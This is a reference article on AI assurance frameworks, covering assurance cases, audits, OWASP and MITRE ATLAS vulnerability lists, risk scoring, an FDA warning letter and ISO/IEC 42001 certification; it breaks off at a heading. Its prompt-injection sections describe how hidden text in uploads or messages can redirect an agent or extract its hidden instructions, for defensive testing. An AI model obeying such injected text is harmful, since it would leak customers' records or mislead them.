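# What AI assurance frameworks cover: vulnerabilities, governance, maturity and trust

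## What AI assurance is and what counts as evidence

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, so that other people can have justified confidence in a stated claim. Those people are usually buyers, regulators or members of the public who cannot inspect the system themselves. The practice began in accountancy, where independent firms examine companies' accounts for those who rely on them, and later spread to cyber security and quality management. Governments and standards bodies now want something similar for AI. The many frameworks developed to provide it include catalogues of known attacks, management standards, maturity scales, scorecards, certificates and laws. They examine different things and accept different kinds of evidence, so a pass under one may be of little use to someone with a different concern.

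"Assurance" has more than one sense. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses the word for an activity, that of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard from the international standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE, uses it for what such activity produces: "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A note in the standard adds that assurance is always about a claim. On that definition, people can assure somebody that an AI system has a particular property, but they cannot assure the system as such.

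### From claim to evidence

ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within certain limits, for a certain time and under stated conditions, with a limit on the uncertainty. Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a system built on a language model that can take actions, such as looking up records) to answer customers' questions about their bills. The company could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that until the end of June version 4 of the agent will reveal one customer's records to another in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations on the company's website. "Our agent is secure" would not qualify because it includes no limits, time period or conditions.

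A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker or an accident can turn into harm. The company worries that a customer might type an instruction that makes the agent fetch someone else's bill. A control is a measure meant to reduce a risk. The company's control is a database permission that lets the agent read only the logged-in user's records. (ISO/IEC/IEEE call controls "risk reduction measures" and include design, review and testing among them.) Evidence is the data that an argument cites to support the claim.

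An assurance case combines these pieces in a form that someone else can check. The companion standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines its structure as a top-level claim with a supporting argument, a set of evidence items, and a narrative introduction. For the billing agent, the argument might run as follows.

1. Testers held 30,000 conversations with version 4 in which they tried to extract other customers' records, and none succeeded.
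2. If the true rate of leaks were one in 10,000 or higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, because (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 is about 0.0498.
3. Real customers will not attack the agent harder or more cleverly than the testers did. The permission settings support this step, since they sit outside the language model and should also stop tricks that no tester thought of.
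4. So the rate is below one in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence.

The arithmetic in the second step is the part least open to doubt. ISO/IEC/IEEE identify three sources of doubt: the inference from supporting claims to the main claim, the context the argument assumes, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence. The standard therefore gives every evidence item four fields. For the test log, the artefact is the log itself. The scope is version 4, accessed through the website in the languages the testers used. The uncertainty includes who ran the tests and how accurately they measured. If the software that flags leaks misses half of them, the same clean run supports a limit of only one in 5,000. The assumptions include that the 30,000 conversations were independent, which is false if the testers pasted the same trick repeatedly.

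Two limits of the method matter a good deal for AI. First, ISO/IEC/IEEE state that their standard places no requirements on the quality of an assurance case's contents, so a well-structured case can still make a weak argument. Second, the company has to revise the case whenever the system, its surroundings or its use changes. If the company replaces the underlying model, most of the case's first step no longer holds. The 2025 vocabulary also excludes the assurance of services that somebody operates and manages on an ongoing basis, which is how most people encounter AI.

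### Audit or assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out to build a framework for outside assessment. It borrows a distinction from business accounting, where an audit checks whether a company's statements and records are accurate, while assurance also looks at the processes that produced them. An AI audit, in the paper's terms, examines what a system does, mostly after deployment, and looks for failures to comply. AI assurance examines both process and outcomes throughout the system's life, and tries to help the developer improve. Audits are one large part of assurance. Under these definitions, an outside examination of the billing agent would count as an audit only if it looked at outcomes alone.

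Many others use "audit" more broadly. Kim and colleagues themselves cite Birhane and colleagues, whose "ecosystem audits" include how people design and deploy a system, and Mökander, who divides audits into process audits and technology-oriented ones. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of checking, lists management systems, processes, products and services as examples of what one can audit. Accountancy does not clearly support the distinction either. The main international standard for assurance work outside company accounts is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). As its title implies, accountants treat a financial audit as one kind of assurance engagement, distinguished by its subject matter.

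So readers can learn little from a report's label about what the assessor examined. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, Thinks Insight & Strategy's research for the UK government, describes organisations within Britain using the same term to mean different things, with further differences between countries. Kim and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because it sounds punitive and they want developers to volunteer. But this friendlier approach can bring assurance closer to consulting. The IAASB separates the two, since consulting generally serves only the client, and an assessor who recommends fixes and later returns to grade them is working close to that line.

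The names for AI assurance vary more than its underlying structure. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government advisory body, takes five elements from accountancy. An engagement involves three parties (whoever is responsible for the thing examined, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the result), an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, enough good evidence, and a conclusion. Of these, AI most often lacks suitable criteria. The UK government has said that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Without agreed criteria, two competent assessors could reach opposite answers. IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one assessor might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months.

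### Four things a framework may examine

AI frameworks differ most in their subject matter. Nearly all of them examine one or more of the following.

| Subject | Question | For the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | What weaknesses could an attacker or an accident turn into harm? | Can a typed instruction make the agent fetch a stranger's bill? |
| Governance | Who decides, who is accountable, and how do problems reach people who can act? | Who may switch off the database permission, and who hears about it? |
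| Maturity | How consistently and completely does the organisation do what it should? | Does every AI team in the company test before release, or only this one? |
| Trust | Do people rely on the system, and do they have good reason to? | Do customers use the agent for their bills, and is it safe for them to do so? |

Governance covers an organisation's policies and who is accountable for them, while maturity is how consistently the organisation follows those policies. A company may have an accountable executive and an excellent written policy that half its teams ignore. Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 address governance through a management system, meaning the documented policies, roles and review cycles by which an organisation runs an activity. A maturity model grades how consistently teams follow them, on a scale.

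Answering one question in the table does not answer the others. A well-governed company can still ship an agent that leaks data, because its staff followed a sound procedure and missed something. A small firm with almost no procedures can ship a safe agent, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether that was luck, and would have little reason to expect the next version to be safe too.

### Trust and trustworthiness

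Trust is a person's or organisation's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of the system or its developer that would justify that reliance. Advertising can increase trust, but trustworthiness changes only when the system or the way the organisation runs it changes.

CDEI set out how trust and trustworthiness can combine. Trust in an untrustworthy system is misplaced and exposes people to harm. If people refuse to trust a system that deserves it, their mistrust is unjustified and they miss out on its benefits. Trust in a trustworthy system is justified, and it is also good when nobody trusts an untrustworthy one.

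This is why more trust is not always better. Suppose the billing agent leaks records in one conversation in 100. If a marketing campaign improves customer confidence and raises the agent's use from 1,000 conversations a month to 10,000, the expected number of leaks rises from 10 to 100. An honest assessment of that agent should lower trust. CDEI allow for this by saying users should be able to direct "their trust or distrust accordingly", but both British documents also present assurance as a route to wider adoption and economic growth. A government or vendor with that aim has a reason to prefer reassuring results. Anyone reading a trust metric, a number or grade meant to express trust or trustworthiness, needs to know which of the two it measures.

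CDEI divides the remaining work into an information problem, which is finding out whether a system deserves trust, and a communication problem, which is telling people the result in a form they can use. Surveys of confidence are relevant to the communication problem, but they cannot solve the information problem, which requires evidence about the system and its makers.

### Kinds of evidence

That evidence covers both how people did the work (process evidence) and what the system does (outcome evidence). Documents such as policies, contracts and design descriptions are the easiest to produce. They record what an organisation intended, and it can write most of them in the week before an assessment. Interviews test whether staff know the policy and where practice departs from it, but they depend on people being candid and remembering accurately, and on the assessor talking to more than just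 managers.

Operating records, such as access logs, approvals, incident reports and transcripts, are harder to produce after the fact. They may be evidence of either kind, since an approval log shows how staff worked and a transcript shows what the agent told a customer. However, they contain only what somebody thought to record. Tests let the assessor choose the conditions, including rare and hostile ones that may not turn up in months of ordinary use, but the results apply only to the version and setting tested. Observed effects, such as actual leaks, complaints or wrongly refused applications, are closest to what people care about. But they appear only after somebody has suffered the harm, and it can be difficult to show that the AI system caused them.

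A large quantity of evidence does not make up for poor quality. The IAASB distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence, meaning its quantity, from its appropriateness, meaning its quality, which the CDEI explains as relevance and reliability. Another 10,000 test conversations with version 3 of the billing agent would add almost no support for a claim about version 4.

The value of process evidence depends on whether organisations that work well produce systems that behave well, a premise few assessors have tested. Kim and colleagues rely on this premise as widely accepted, and say that establishing the causal link would take long studies across many fields. They assess both process and system behaviour because each gives an incomplete signal. The premise is plausible, but it is weakest for systems whose behaviour surprises even careful developers. For those systems, a record of good process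 should carry less weight against a bad test result.

### How well, for how long and how sure

Accountants distinguish between a control that is well designed and one that has been shown to work over a period, a distinction that AI frameworks often blur. To judge the design of the billing agent's database permission, an assessor reads the settings on one day and asks whether they would stop the leak if active. To judge its operation, the assessor samples records from a period, say January to June, to check whether the permission stayed active and whether staff followed up each exception. If an engineer switched it off for a weekend in March to fix a fault, the control passes on design but fails on operation. The IAASB offers a model of the stronger statement, that a company's internal control "operated effectively" against named criteria "during the period", while a report that gives a single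 date usually supports a much weaker claim.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, ask that a control not only exist but also be adequate for the risk in question, effective on operational evidence, and sustainable without prohibitive cost or endless manual work. They trace a path from regulation to claim, risk, policy, control, evidence and audit, with the findings returning to those who govern. They argue that occasional, document-based audits cannot keep track of agents that appear briefly, behave differently from run to run and call on many other tools, and they propose continuous monitoring modelled on cyber security. Their diagnosis is more persuasive than their evidence for the remedy, because they scored their framework on a benchmark they made themselves. Continuous monitoring also shares a weakness of all operating records, which can show that a permission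 was active all year but miss an unanticipated attack that bypassed it.

The other distinction is how sure the assessor is. In a reasonable assurance engagement, as the IAASB defines it, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as that the control operated effectively. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. The practitioner does less work for a limited conclusion and may rely on questioning staff and comparing trends, with little or no testing of controls, smaller samples, and quarterly figures instead of monthly ones.

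The meaning of "we found nothing wrong" depends on how hard the assessor looked. The IAASB concedes that limited assurance covers a wide range and that practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. The range runs from just above the level likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB therefore requires the report to summarise the procedures. It also holds that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are unsuitable for limited assurance. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because assessors test samples, use judgment and rely on evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive.

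### Who does the judging

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the thing assessed. A first-party assessment is done by the provider, or by a consultant working under the provider's control. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a customer checking a supplier or a regulator protecting consumers. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Kim and colleagues use "third party" more loosely, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include colleagues in the same organisation. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, organisation or person meets set requirements, so it can be no stronger than those requirements. Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal recognition that an assessor is competent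 and impartial. According to ISO/IEC, that body's authority may come from government, contracts, the owner of the certification scheme or acceptance by the market.

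## Lists of vulnerabilities: OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Testers usually decide what to try on the billing agent by starting with a published list of known weaknesses. Two organisations maintain the best-known lists for AI. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes short, ranked lists of security risks for software teams. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a much longer catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. A company usually applies either list to its own product, so the result is a first-party assessment unless the company hires someone independent.

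### How OWASP compiles its lists

OWASP has two current lists, and both apply to the billing agent. The Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, published in August, covers software in which a large language model (LLM) is one component. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, covers systems in which the model acts by calling tools, keeping memory between sessions and triggering events in other systems.

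The LLM list has always rested mainly on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, OWASP (2026) also tested their judgement against recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a security company, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It also reports that the vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. The table gives the resulting order, with an invented example of each risk for the billing agent.

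| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Entry | Example for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text in a message or uploaded file changes what the agent does |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The agent shows one customer's bill to another |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The agent can issue refunds, though its job is to answer questions |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A software package from outside arrives with a hidden flaw |
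| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody plants false examples in the training data |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Cheap requests from an attacker run up a huge computing bill |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The agent confidently gives the wrong payment deadline |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A customer extracts the agent's hidden instructions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The agent's document search returns a stranger's files |
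| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The website runs code that appears in the agent's reply |

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would also be low if attacks went unnoticed or unreported. The data therefore don't establish Invicti's conclusion that low counts mean the defences are working. Misinformation had the widest gap, in the opposite direction. It came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, but rose only two places in the ranking. The ranking therefore mostly reflects what practitioners worry about and is a poor guide to how often each problem occurs.

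The agentic list relies on expert review and examples. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe a review board with members from organisations including the US standards agency NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. In their announcement, they name an incident for six of the ten entries, including the use of hidden prompts to steal data through an office assistant. They name none for cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, or for insecure communication between agents.

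### What ATLAS records

ATLAS is organised by what an attacker is trying to do. The July 2026 data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics, which are goals such as reconnaissance, gaining access or stealing data. Each tactic has techniques, which are ways of reaching that goal. Each technique has an identifier, a description, dates, the kinds of system it applies to, any references, and sometimes a link to the matching entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyber attacks. An OWASP entry is closer to advice, as it explains a risk, sketches scenarios and recommends mitigations.

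ATLAS techniques also carry a maturity grade, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind a technique. It is unrelated to the maturity of an organisation. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system. A technique can have a low grade and still have caused heavy losses. MITRE grades phishing with deepfakes as "Feasible", even though the same entry cites real frauds, one of which reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The likely reason is that those frauds targeted people rather than AI systems.

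New entries come from MITRE's staff, outside submissions and a group of member organisations that includes Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one phase of this work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now issues updates monthly. The contributors know a lot about attacks on large companies with security teams, but probably less about problems at a five-person firm.

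### Prompt injection, from threat model to fix

Prompt injection happens when input to a language model changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* separates direct injection, where the attacker supplies the text to the model, from indirect injection, where the text reaches the model through another source, such as a document. In a third form, an action by the user or an event in the system triggers the injection.

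A team starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause what harm and by which route. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a checklist from the security firm Citadelo, recommends mapping every place where untrusted content can reach the model and identifying the worst possible outcome. For the billing agent, those places might be the chat box, the PDF bills that customers upload and the emails that staff paste into an account. The worst outcome depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only read one customer's bills can do less damage than one that can search every account and issue refunds.

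The team then writes a test with a clear failure condition, such as any reply containing a record that does not belong to the logged-in customer. Cunningham and Dotter describe reusable test scenarios for prompt injection against company chatbots, with code that lets a team swap in different models. Wilson (2025), in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, argues for automating such tests during software development to check whether the protective guidelines work. The team should repeat each attempt, because an attack may fail many times against a language model and then succeed.

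A fix can work without making the model immune. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's advice to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. Citadelo's version of this advice is to run tools with the user's permissions rather than the agent's. For the billing agent, this means applying the database permission described at the start of this reference and removing any refund tool the agent does not need. The team then reruns the tests and keeps them for the next change of model.

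This fix is good but partial, because text hidden in an uploaded bill could still make the agent give the customer a false address for payments without touching anybody else's records. The original test would miss this attack, so the team has to add another failure condition to the threat model.

### What severity scores measure

A team with 30 findings needs a way to choose which to fix first. The standard tool in cyber security is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a weakness from 0 to 10. The assessor records how hard the weakness is to exploit, such as whether the attacker needs an account or a victim who clicks, and how badly it could damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Scores of 9 or more count as critical. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, and the 2026 list includes a mapping to it.

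An OWASP rank compares categories of risk across the industry, and an ATLAS maturity grade describes the evidence for a technique, so neither gives the severity of a particular finding.

The basic CVSS score describes how bad a weakness is, not how likely an attack is in a particular company. CVSS has optional ratings for threats and local conditions, but somebody has to fill them in. Weaknesses also combine. According to Invicti, OWASP treats hidden context exposure as anything from informational to critical, because leaked instructions may be harmless alone but may also make a much worse attack possible. The success rate of an attack also matters for AI systems. A trick that works once in 1,000 attempts is a small problem for an agent with ten users but a serious one for an agent that attackers can query all night. An attack score also has no obvious place for misinformation that arises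 without an attacker, and it doesn't record whether anyone has the authority and budget to fix the weakness.

### A governance risk score

In *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework* (*Information*, 2026), Muhammad and Yow object that OWASP's list and ATLAS identify threats without scoring them. They propose turning identified vulnerabilities into a governance risk score and requiring stronger evidence as that score rises.

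An assessor rates likelihood (L) and impact (I) from 0 to 1 and combines them:

U = 1 − e^(−k·L·I)

The constant k sets how quickly the result climbs. The governance risk score (GRS) is then a weighted average of U and five more ratings (M₁ to M₅), with weights (α and β₁ to β₅) that add up to one:

GRS = αU + β₁M₁ + … + β₅M₅

The five ratings cover how sensitive the context is, which governance obligations apply, how exposed the technology is, how uncertain or hostile its surroundings are, and how much risk remains after controls. Two indices grade the developer's evidence. The traceability index (TAI) includes dataset versions, logs and whether a rerun reproduces the results. The explainability index (EAI) measures whether the system's explanations are faithful, stable and useful to people. Each risk tier sets a minimum for both indices, so a low score on either can block deployment. An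 overall assurance adequacy score (AAS) combines risk and evidence; the published values fit the square root of GRS multiplied by the smaller index.

The paper's data are five simulated cases built from three AI systems, with these results.

| Case | GRS | TAI | EAI | AAS | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection, laboratory | 0.62 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.665 | Pilot or controlled rollout |
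| Intrusion detection, operations centre | 0.83 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.770 | Deploy with controls |
| Biometric access, weak evidence | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.48 | Block |
| Biometric access, strong evidence | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.814 | Deploy with audits |
| Credit scoring | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.782 | Deploy with controls |

The biometric pair illustrates the idea best because risk is equal and only the evidence changes the decision. In the intrusion detection pair, both versions have the same evidence, but the riskier one gets the higher adequacy score. This contradicts Muhammad and Yow's statement that higher risk lowers the score at a fixed level of assurance. The deployment decision is unaffected because it compares the two indices directly with the tier's minimums and doesn't use the adequacy score.

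The decision is still sensitive to choices that have little to do with the system. Suppose an assessor gives the billing agent a likelihood of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8, with half the total weight on U, and the other five ratings contribute 0.28. With k at 3, the GRS is about 0.63, which is moderate risk and requires both indices to reach 0.60. With k at 5, it is about 0.71, which is high risk and requires 0.70. Changing k would therefore move an agent with 0.65 on both indices from a controlled rollout to a block. Muhammad and Yow recommend varying the weights to check whether the decision holds, and users of the method should do the same with k.

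Oddly, a system with a GRS below 0.30 may run only in a research sandbox, however good its evidence, so lowering the risk of an internal tool from 0.31 to 0.29 could take it out of service. Yet a system with the maximum risk score may be deployed if its records and explanations are good enough. Neither index measures whether the system resists attack, and a billing agent could leak records even if it logged every leak. Muhammad and Yow say their method should accompany separate security and privacy frameworks. They leave the most important test, whether the decisions predict incidents in real organisations, for future work.

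### What a clean result supports

Lists of vulnerabilities give developers, testers and buyers a common name for each problem, so a customer can ask a supplier for its results on prompt injection without first negotiating what the term means. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a note from a software consultancy, observes that without a shared vocabulary teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. A listed risk also gives testers something specific to try, and their test logs provide outcome evidence, which policy documents cannot supply.

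Passing every test on a list shows that a system is safe only if the list includes every important way to fail. OWASP says that neither of its AI lists is complete on its own. The growth of ATLAS gives some idea of how much a list can miss. In September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, 112 in all. By August 2026, the training company EC-Council counted 170 techniques. If that figure includes sub-techniques, about a third of the newer catalogue was absent 11 months earlier. Some additions may be finer divisions of old entries, but a team that passed every test in 2025 had still not tested for many methods that MITRE now describes.

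Even a complete list of vulnerabilities would not ensure that controls stay in place. If the engineer who set the billing agent's database permission leaves and nobody else knows why it exists, a colleague may remove it to fix a slow search. The old test log would still be accurate, but it would not show who owned the control, who had to approve a change or whether anyone would run the tests again.

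### Purolea: a failure without an attack

One real example is Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. It made homeopathic products, including some it labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the firm in October 2025. The FDA's resulting warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), states that the firm used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records. These documents set out what a product must contain and how to make it.

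The FDA found that the firm had not reviewed the documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with manufacturing rules. Investigators also found that it had distributed products without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The firm replied that it did not know of the legal requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. A commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), describes the case as the first in which the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting these rules.

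The closest match to this case on OWASP's LLM list is misinformation, which, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, includes incomplete output credible enough to influence a human decision. The account describes no prompt injection, model poisoning or data theft. An agent that drafts production procedures and omits validation could fit the description of misinformation, but the letter does not record what the firm asked the agent, and the FDA did not test the agent. A better-informed agent might have led the firm to validate its process, but the firm would still have had a duty to check the documents.

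The AI was also only part of the problem. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and the firm released products without testing them for microbes. It relied on suppliers' test certificates without establishing whether they were reliable. Such a firm might well have skipped validation even without AI. The letter supports the narrower conclusion that unreviewed AI output gave the firm documents that looked like a quality system when it had not done the work behind them.

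The FDA set an organisational requirement for Purolea, which had stopped production. If the firm resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear the output. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes no ban on the technology, and an attorney told the publication that the action does not mean the agency opposes AI.

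### Do newer lists cover organisations?

Defenders of the lists can reply that this criticism is out of date. The agentic list has an entry for human-agent trust exploitation. In an appendix, the 2026 LLM list maps its risks to nine other frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which it says extends its work on controls, identity, governance and testing to enforcement while an agent runs.

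The reply is partly right. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines the trust entry as exploiting people's over-trust to manipulate them or extract sensitive data. Purolea trusted its agent too much, but nobody manipulated the company. A mapping shows a security team where another framework covers a subject, but the team can complete the whole table without appointing anybody. Runtime controls can stop an agent from sending a file or calling a forbidden tool, which would help considerably with the billing agent. They would not reveal that a factory had omitted a step that no agent was asked to perform.

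OWASP addresses organisations more directly in its separate maturity model for agent security, and AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, includes requirements on accountability. Most organisational items are in documents that accompany the vulnerability lists. Some controls address both vulnerabilities and how an organisation works, such as a rule that a person must approve an agent's output before anyone uses it. That rule would have put Purolea's documents in front of a human reader, but the reader could have caught the missing validation only if they knew that the law required it.

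## Certified governance: ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Somebody at the billing company has to be responsible for the database permission, approve changes to it and know which laws apply to the agent. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first international standard for managing such duties across an organisation's AI work. A company that meets its requirements can get a certificate from an outside auditor. NIST, the US standards agency, covers many of the same topics in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which has no certificate.

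### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation and not to any particular model. Organisations of any size can adopt it, whether they develop AI or only use it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the international text without changes, and SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, lists a European edition from May 2026. (European standards bodies have drafted a separate quality-management standard for the EU's AI Act.)

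The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as ISO's standards for quality and security management. A company that already runs a management system based on one of those standards can therefore extend it to AI.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | For the billing company |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, whose needs matter and what the system covers | It includes the billing agent but leaves out a tool that screens job applicants |
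| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The head of customer service answers for the agent |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess risks and impacts, choose controls | It decides what rate of leaks it would accept |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent people and documents | Staff who check the agent's answers learn the billing rules |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and reassess at intervals or after significant changes | A new model leads to a new risk assessment |
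| 9. Evaluation | Monitor, hold internal audits and report to top management | Directors see the leak figures |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | It finds out why nobody noticed a leak |

Suppose again that the engineer who set the database permission has left, and a colleague wants to remove it to speed up searches. Clause 8 requires the company to control planned changes, so the colleague should need approval, and the approver can look up the reason for the permission in the risk records. If the colleague removes it without asking, an internal audit may discover this. Clause 10 then requires the company to deal with the consequences, find the cause and check for similar lapses. The colleague could still remove the permission, but the company no longer relies on one person to remember why it was set.

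### Choosing the controls

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine areas: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for outsiders, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. A company does not have to adopt them all. It assesses its risks against its own criteria, decides how to treat them and works out which controls it needs to do so. It then checks its choices against Annex A to make sure it has not left out any necessary controls.

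The result is a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives a reason for each inclusion or exclusion. Part of the billing company's statement might look like this.

| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.3 Reporting of concerns | Include | Staff who notice a leak need a safe way to report it |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Include | Investigators will need a record of what the agent did |
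| A.7.6 Data preparation | Exclude | The company buys a finished model and prepares no training data |
| The company's own: the agent reads only the logged-in user's records | Include | The risk assessment calls for it, and Annex A has nothing so specific |

A designated manager then approves the treatment plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

Only the last row protects customers' records, and the company had to think of it unaided. Annex A's instructions are mostly broad, and 25 of its 38 controls require the organisation to document something, such as a policy, a process or a set of criteria. An accompanying annex gives more detailed guidance, but companies don't have to justify departing from it. Its advice on documenting a system's design lists data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion (reconstructing private training data from a model) as AI-specific threats, but not prompt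 injection, which OWASP ranks first. A company that uses the standard therefore still needs a current list of vulnerabilities for its risk assessment.

### The impact assessment

The risk assessment covers consequences for the company and for other people. A separate AI system impact assessment covers only consequences for individuals, groups and societies, and the company must consider its results when assessing risk. The impact assessment must cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of the place and legal system in which the AI operates.

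For the billing agent, a wrong payment deadline could cost a customer a late fee or damage their credit record. A violent former partner who knows a customer's password could use the agent to find the customer's new address. The database permission would not prevent this, because the former partner would be logged in as the customer. A security team that tested only for leaks between accounts would probably miss this risk. The standard's guidance recommends considering the specific needs of children, older people, disabled people and workers, and consulting experts or users where necessary.

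The company must document the results, but it decides whether to show them to anyone outside the company. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, it also sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and no clause specifies a level of harm at which it must withdraw a system.

### Certification, step by step

To get certified, a company first applies to a certification body, a firm that audits organisations against standards, and says which of its activities the certificate should cover. The certifier then works out how long the audit should take. Under the January 2025 final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers, the length depends on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with adjustments for other factors (ISO, 2025).

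The first audit has two stages under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. In the first stage, the auditors review documents, including the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability and the internal audit reports. They check that the scope makes sense and that the company is ready for a full audit. A company that has never held an internal audit may learn at this stage that it isn't ready.

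In the second stage, the auditors check whether people follow the documents. They visit the company, interview staff and compare a sample of records with the procedures. They can do some of this remotely. For example, they might ask an engineer how a change to the agent gets approved, then look for the approvals on several recent changes.

Sampling saves time but can miss occasional lapses. Suppose the company made 40 changes to the agent in a year and two of them skipped approval. If the auditors pick eight at random, the chance that they miss both is (32/40) × (31/39), or about 64 per cent. They would have to check 31 of the 40 to bring that chance below 5 per cent. A small sample is enough to expose a procedure that staff routinely ignore, but a clean sample of eight is weak evidence that nobody bypassed it. Auditors can improve their odds of finding lapses by choosing the riskiest changes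 instead of a random sample.

The auditors record each unmet requirement as a nonconformity. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. The auditors would probably classify a failure to carry out any impact assessment as major, and one unsigned approval among many as minor. The company must correct a major nonconformity before it can receive a certificate, but the certifier can accept a plan for correcting a minor one.

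Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then reviews the report and decides whether to issue the certificate. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an online index of standards, gives the usual cycle as three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Surveillance audits are shorter and check parts of the system, including what the company did about earlier findings. The company needs a recertification audit at the end of the cycle. The published edition of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) also provides for special audits and for suspending, withdrawing or narrowing a certificate.

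The certifier visits only once a year. If the company replaces the agent's model a month after an audit, clause 8 requires it to reassess the risks, but the certifier may not check whether it did until the next audit, 11 months later.

### What certifiers must do

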